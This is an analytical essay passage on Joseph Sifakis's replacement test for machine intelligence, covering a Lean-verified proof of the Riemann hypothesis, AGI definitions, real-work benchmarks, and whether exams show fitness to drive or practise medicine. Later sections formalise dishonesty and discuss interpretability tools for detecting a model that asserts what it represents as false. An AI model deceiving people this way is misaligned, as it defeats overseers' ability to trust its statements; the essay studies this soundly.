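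This oracle has now checked a major result. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. People have to judge that, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

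The verdict establishes whether the proof is correct, but it shows little about which other theorems Claude could prove. To find that out, a tester would need a sample of statements and a measure of coverage, as with any other task. The result is also not a pass in the replacement test. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, so the system under test would be a mathematician and a machine together. And no human had proved the hypothesis before, so the test did not require a replacement to prove it.

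With a proof checker such as Lean, though, the user may not need to know how reliable the system is. If a model produced one valid proof in a thousand attempts, Lean would reject the other 999 before anyone relied on them. An oracle for driving can check the rules just as strictly, but on a real road it can report a collision only after it happens.

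## What the test says about claims of general intelligence

A replacement test covers one task, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. In 2023, Sifakis argued that nobody can call one system smarter than another without naming a task and a criterion. He concluded that there are many intelligences, each an ability to perform some task purposefully in some setting. Human intelligence is a set of such abilities. It evolved in one physical environment and would have turned out differently on another planet, so he did not consider it "general purpose". He therefore held that anyone who claims a machine has general intelligence should take humans as the reference and run replacement tests for "a characteristic set of tasks requiring human skills".

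Those tasks can't all be puzzles. Sifakis expected a machine to easily win a virtual-reality game that rewards memory and calculation, but people also use their intelligence to handle objects and deal with one another. An electrician has to work out where a fault is, reach it without damaging the ceiling, and explain the bill. Sifakis ranked agents by how much of the world they can make sense of and how many goals and other agents they can handle. In 2023, he put most AI at the bottom of both scales, with one domain and one goal, and humans at the top.

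### Stop signs and tax returns

Sifakis expected machines to fall short partly because they lack common sense. He uses the term for the vast model of the world that people build throughout their lives and use to interpret what they see and hear. A driver recognises a stop sign partly covered in snow because she knows what stop signs are, but he argued that a neural network has to train on stop signs in all weathers.

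He also argued that people choose among many goals by weighing each action on several scales of value, such as the economic, the legal and the moral. A false tax return may bring in money but lead to a penalty, so the person must decide how much legal risk the money is worth. Society shapes these scales through rewards and punishments. Since researchers understand this mechanism poorly, Sifakis wanted proof that optimisation methods could capture it before he would believe in machines with human values.

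Machines can find patterns in data with far too many variables for a person to grasp. Sifakis drew a "space of possible intelligences" with two axes, the first for skill with knowledge extracted from data and the second for skill with symbolic knowledge, such as concepts and rules. Neural networks do well on the first axis and humans on the second. A superintelligent agent would sit in the top right corner, combining both skills to the highest degree.

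The diagram doesn't fit well with the replacement test. Its axes describe the knowledge a system uses, but the test records only whether the system succeeds, so two systems with identical results could be far apart on the diagram.

### AGI as a matter of employment

Some advocates of AGI already define it by tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, comes even closer to Sifakis's idea. Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which machines must do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

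Someone who holds such a definition can accept Sifakis's demand for tasks and criteria and still think AGI is close. They can also use his rule to question his forecasts. If only success counts, it does not matter whether a machine recognises the snow-covered stop sign by common sense or from training on a million others like it. His reasons for doubt are then predictions about which tests machines will fail, and only the tests can confirm them. His insistence on physical tasks is also open to dispute, since being unable to drive does not make a paralysed mathematician less intelligent.

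The disagreement is therefore about tasks and evidence. Sifakis's test as stated cannot settle it, because he never lists the tasks in his characteristic set. A machine might pass on a list of office tasks and fail once someone added nursing. Nilsson's list is at least definite, though it leaves out everything people do without pay, such as raising their own children.

Sifakis doesn't say which human the machine should replace. If it has to match a specialist at every task, the machine would have to do more than any human can, since no one person can replace a surgeon, a plumber and a judge. Even two good doctors could not replace each other under his strict rule, because each will catch some illnesses that the other misses. A usable test of general intelligence would therefore probably have to compare success rates.

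### Trying models on real work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) came close to Sifakis's design in *Remote Labor Index*, a study of paid work. They gave AI agents the briefs for 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the freelancer's. Because a human had succeeded at every project, every failure by an agent counted against it, as it would in a replacement test. The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved a great deal since the study appeared in October 2025, so its design is now more interesting than the score.

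A system that succeeds at separate tasks may still fail at a job that combines them. In his 2026 paper, Sifakis notes that language models generally translate plain-language questions into database queries with less than 90% accuracy. If a job needs ten queries and each has a 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. If the agent noticed every wrong query and tried once more, each step would succeed 99% of the time, and all ten would succeed about 90% of the time. The agent's reliability therefore depends heavily on whether it can recognise its own mistakes.

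Sifakis made a related point about driving in *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强，AI闯祸必须对开发者追责*, an interview by 吴 (2026) for the Chinese news outlet The Paper. He said that a car may perform each manoeuvre reliably and still be unreliable when combining several. He added that driving systems can cope well with situations that people find hard and badly with ones that people find easy. If other skills are as uneven, a machine's success at jobs that people find difficult does not show that it can do the simple ones.

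### Where AI has overtaken his expectations

Sifakis ended his 2023 paper by doubting that data-driven techniques could emulate all human abilities with symbolic knowledge. He thought machines had a long way to go to match human "power of abstraction and creativity". AI has exceeded that expectation in mathematics. Even with a mathematician guiding the approach, Claude could not have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a great capacity for abstraction. His view that AI is confined to one domain and one task is also out of date, since a single model can now write software, prove theorems and answer customers' questions.

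His doubts about data-driven techniques are harder to judge. Lean works with symbolic rules, so one could place Claude and Lean together near the top right corner of his diagram. But Lean only checked the proof and did not supply the ideas.

Sifakis's expectations have held up better outside mathematics. The open autopilots that passed a hard test but failed an easier version lacked the consistency he associates with human understanding. The robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco when the traffic lights went out also lacked it, in a different way. But his 2026 statement that today's agents fail in the unpredictable physical world is too sweeping, because those same robotaxis rarely injure anyone.

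Sifakis now concedes part of this. 蒋 (2026), in *图灵奖得主斯发基斯：AI自我演化叙事的背后，是公司利益与责任规避*, covered his 20 October talk for the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. Sifakis said that AI already surpasses humans at some tasks and shows signs of improving itself, but that full autonomy is still far off. He said agents are good at destructive tasks, such as finding counterexamples and security holes, but weak at constructive ones, such as managing a business.

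A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to class as destruction. The better dividing line may be how easily someone can check the result. A break-in either works or doesn't, and Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, but it may take years to tell whether a business decision was good. That would fit Sifakis's framework, which depends on having a clear criterion and a reliable oracle.

### Passing the exam without getting the job

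*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, from September 2026, raises a different problem, which is what to do with a machine that passes. Sifakis distinguishes behavioural properties, which a tester can judge from inputs and outputs, from cognitive properties, which depend on what an agent knows and how it decides. Safety, security and usefulness are behavioural, while honesty and responsibility, which he argues some jobs require, are cognitive.

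Sifakis thinks an AI that passes the human driving test should still not get a licence. When a person passes, we assume that she has a mental model of the world, understands the traffic rules, is aware of what other drivers intend and can make ethical judgements in unforeseen situations. The test checks little of this directly. An AI's pass shows only that its outputs resemble a competent driver's under test conditions.

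Sifakis says the same of medicine. An AI could probably pass the final examinations as well as students do, but it would lack the empathy, judgement and accountability that make a doctor trustworthy, and it could not explain and justify its decisions. A doctor also knows the rules and may face punishment for breaking them, but Sifakis remarks that it makes no sense to jail a machine.

Sifakis had already considered examinations in 2023. He objected then that neural networks change their answers when someone slightly rewords the question, and that people are better at avoiding contradictions. A longer exam could expose both faults, but his new objection would stand even if no exam ever revealed a fault.

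Honesty shows why. If an agent asserts that the Earth is flat, its words alone do not reveal whether it is lying or ignorant. Sifakis defines agent x as dishonest about a statement p if

says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

that is, if x says p while knowing that p is false. A tester can observe the first half. Checking the second requires access to what the agent knows.

The formula is a useful start, but it does not quite capture dishonesty. An actor who says on stage that the Earth is flat satisfies it without deceiving anyone. It also excludes failed lies and cases where a salesman misleads a customer using only true statements. For an example of a failed lie, suppose someone wrongly believes that a bridge is closed and tells a rival that it is open, hoping to send him the wrong way. He means to deceive, but he does not *know* that the bridge is closed, because it is open.

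Sifakis gives a similar formula for irresponsibility. An agent acts irresponsibly if it knowingly does something that its norms, the rules stored in its knowledge base, prohibit. If it doesn't know of the prohibition, he does not hold it responsible. Taken alone, this would let a manufacturer clear a car of responsibility for every traffic offence by leaving out the traffic rules. The blame would then have to fall on the manufacturer, where Sifakis places it anyway.

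### From irrelevant to indispensable

In 2023, Sifakis criticized researchers who superficially attributed beliefs, desires and intentions to machines, calling such considerations "technically irrelevant". Once engineers implement these attributes, he noted, they become stored knowledge, a set of possible goals and a plan. He particularly objected to the suggestion that one can show only that an agent acts for the right reasons, not that it always does the right thing. He also called AI alignment with human values "completely unfounded", because nobody understands how human volition arises.

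By 2026, Sifakis wants "solid evidence that the system is ethically and rationally aligned with human values" before AI practises medicine. His standard now includes the demand for an agent's reasons that he once dismissed.

Sifakis draws on John Searle's Chinese room in both 2023 and 2026. In this thought experiment from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and so appears to understand the language. In 2023, Sifakis concluded that engineers should not build requirements on understanding, since no experiment can detect it. In 2026, he concludes that experiments on behaviour are not enough.

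In both papers, Sifakis refuses to credit a system with a property that nobody can check, and he still thinks that most research on responsible AI credits systems with such properties. He classes many supposed ethical failures as safety or security problems. In his view, a chatbot that gives instructions for making a bomb has reproduced material from its training data, not chosen to break a moral rule. He has added a way to check cognitive properties, at least in principle, for an agent whose goals, norms and knowledge are open to inspection. He remains unsure how far anyone should try to align machines with human values, since developers decide what the machines need and punishment cannot make them suffer.

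After this change, the replacement test can still show whether a machine can do a task, though it could never assess honesty. But Sifakis had also offered it as an operational definition of intelligence, with autonomous cars that replace drivers as the leading example. If a machine can pass and still be unfit to replace the driver, passing shows less than the test's name implies. On trust, Sifakis has moved towards Block, who argued in 1981 that a system's inner workings matter as well as its behaviour.

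Even so, Sifakis may have conceded too much, because behaviour can refute a claim about how a system decides, even if it can't prove one. A car with no real model of the world should eventually do something foolish in a situation that the driving test left out, and a tester could look for such failures by widening the test context. Sifakis himself uses behaviour as evidence against a cognitive property. He classes rationality as such a property, and it requires, among other things, that an agent that passes a hard test also pass an easier one. His evidence that autopilots are not rational comes from simulations in which Li and colleagues observed only how the cars behaved.

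Accountability depends on who has to pay or go to prison when something goes wrong, so neither a test of behaviour nor an inspection of the machine's memory could establish it. A legislature can decide who that is without knowing how the machine works.

### Reading what a model knows

Sifakis writes that current AI systems do not give access to their internal knowledge and reasoning. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, are trying to provide that access. If one of their tools showed that a model asserted a statement while representing it as false, that would be evidence for the second half of the formula for dishonesty.

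But such a tool could be wrong. To measure how often, researchers need cases in which they know independently what the model knows. Those are easiest to arrange for simple facts. It is much harder to establish in advance whether a model knows that its advice will harm a patient.

Sifakis would rather build agents with an explicit knowledge base from the start. This makes inspection easier only if the knowledge base controls what the agent does. If a neural network chooses the action and the knowledge base only supplies background information, a tester could find the right norms in the knowledge base and still not know whether they affected the decision.

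### Company claims and who judges them

In his 2026 paper, Sifakis criticizes AGI's proponents, who he says suggest that AI has already achieved its goals within the limits of machine learning. He calls the hope that reasoning will emerge from ever larger models a "technically unfounded gamble" that also justifies investments only the richest companies can afford. He made a similar argument in July to China's state broadcaster, 央视, in *图灵奖得主约瑟夫·希发基思：中国倡导人工智能向善的理念意义重大* (2026). He said some technology giants promote the deterministic view that machines will inevitably defeat humans and that people will no longer direct their own history. He also said that today's AI mostly answers questions, leaving people only to accept or reject the result, and is still far from a collaborative AI that would explain its suggestions clearly.

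By October, his main concern was liability. He argued, 蒋 reports, that stories of AI evolving by itself towards superintelligence benefit some companies, because they excuse the release of unsafe systems and help developers escape responsibility. He told 吴 that a developer should not avoid blame for a cyberattack by claiming that the system was too clever or acted on its own. He wants unsafe systems kept out of use and developers and manufacturers held liable for harm, but he does not want to slow AI down, which some in the industry have proposed.

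A claim can be true even if a company profits from it, so these remarks are not evidence against AGI. They are more relevant to who should assess it. Sifakis told 吴 that it was unacceptable for the people who build a system also to decide whether it is safe, and he rejected assessment bodies set up by AI companies. He was talking about safety, but the same argument applies to intelligence. A company that announces AGI based on its own tests has chosen the tasks, the criterion and the oracle, and any of those choices can make a failing system pass.
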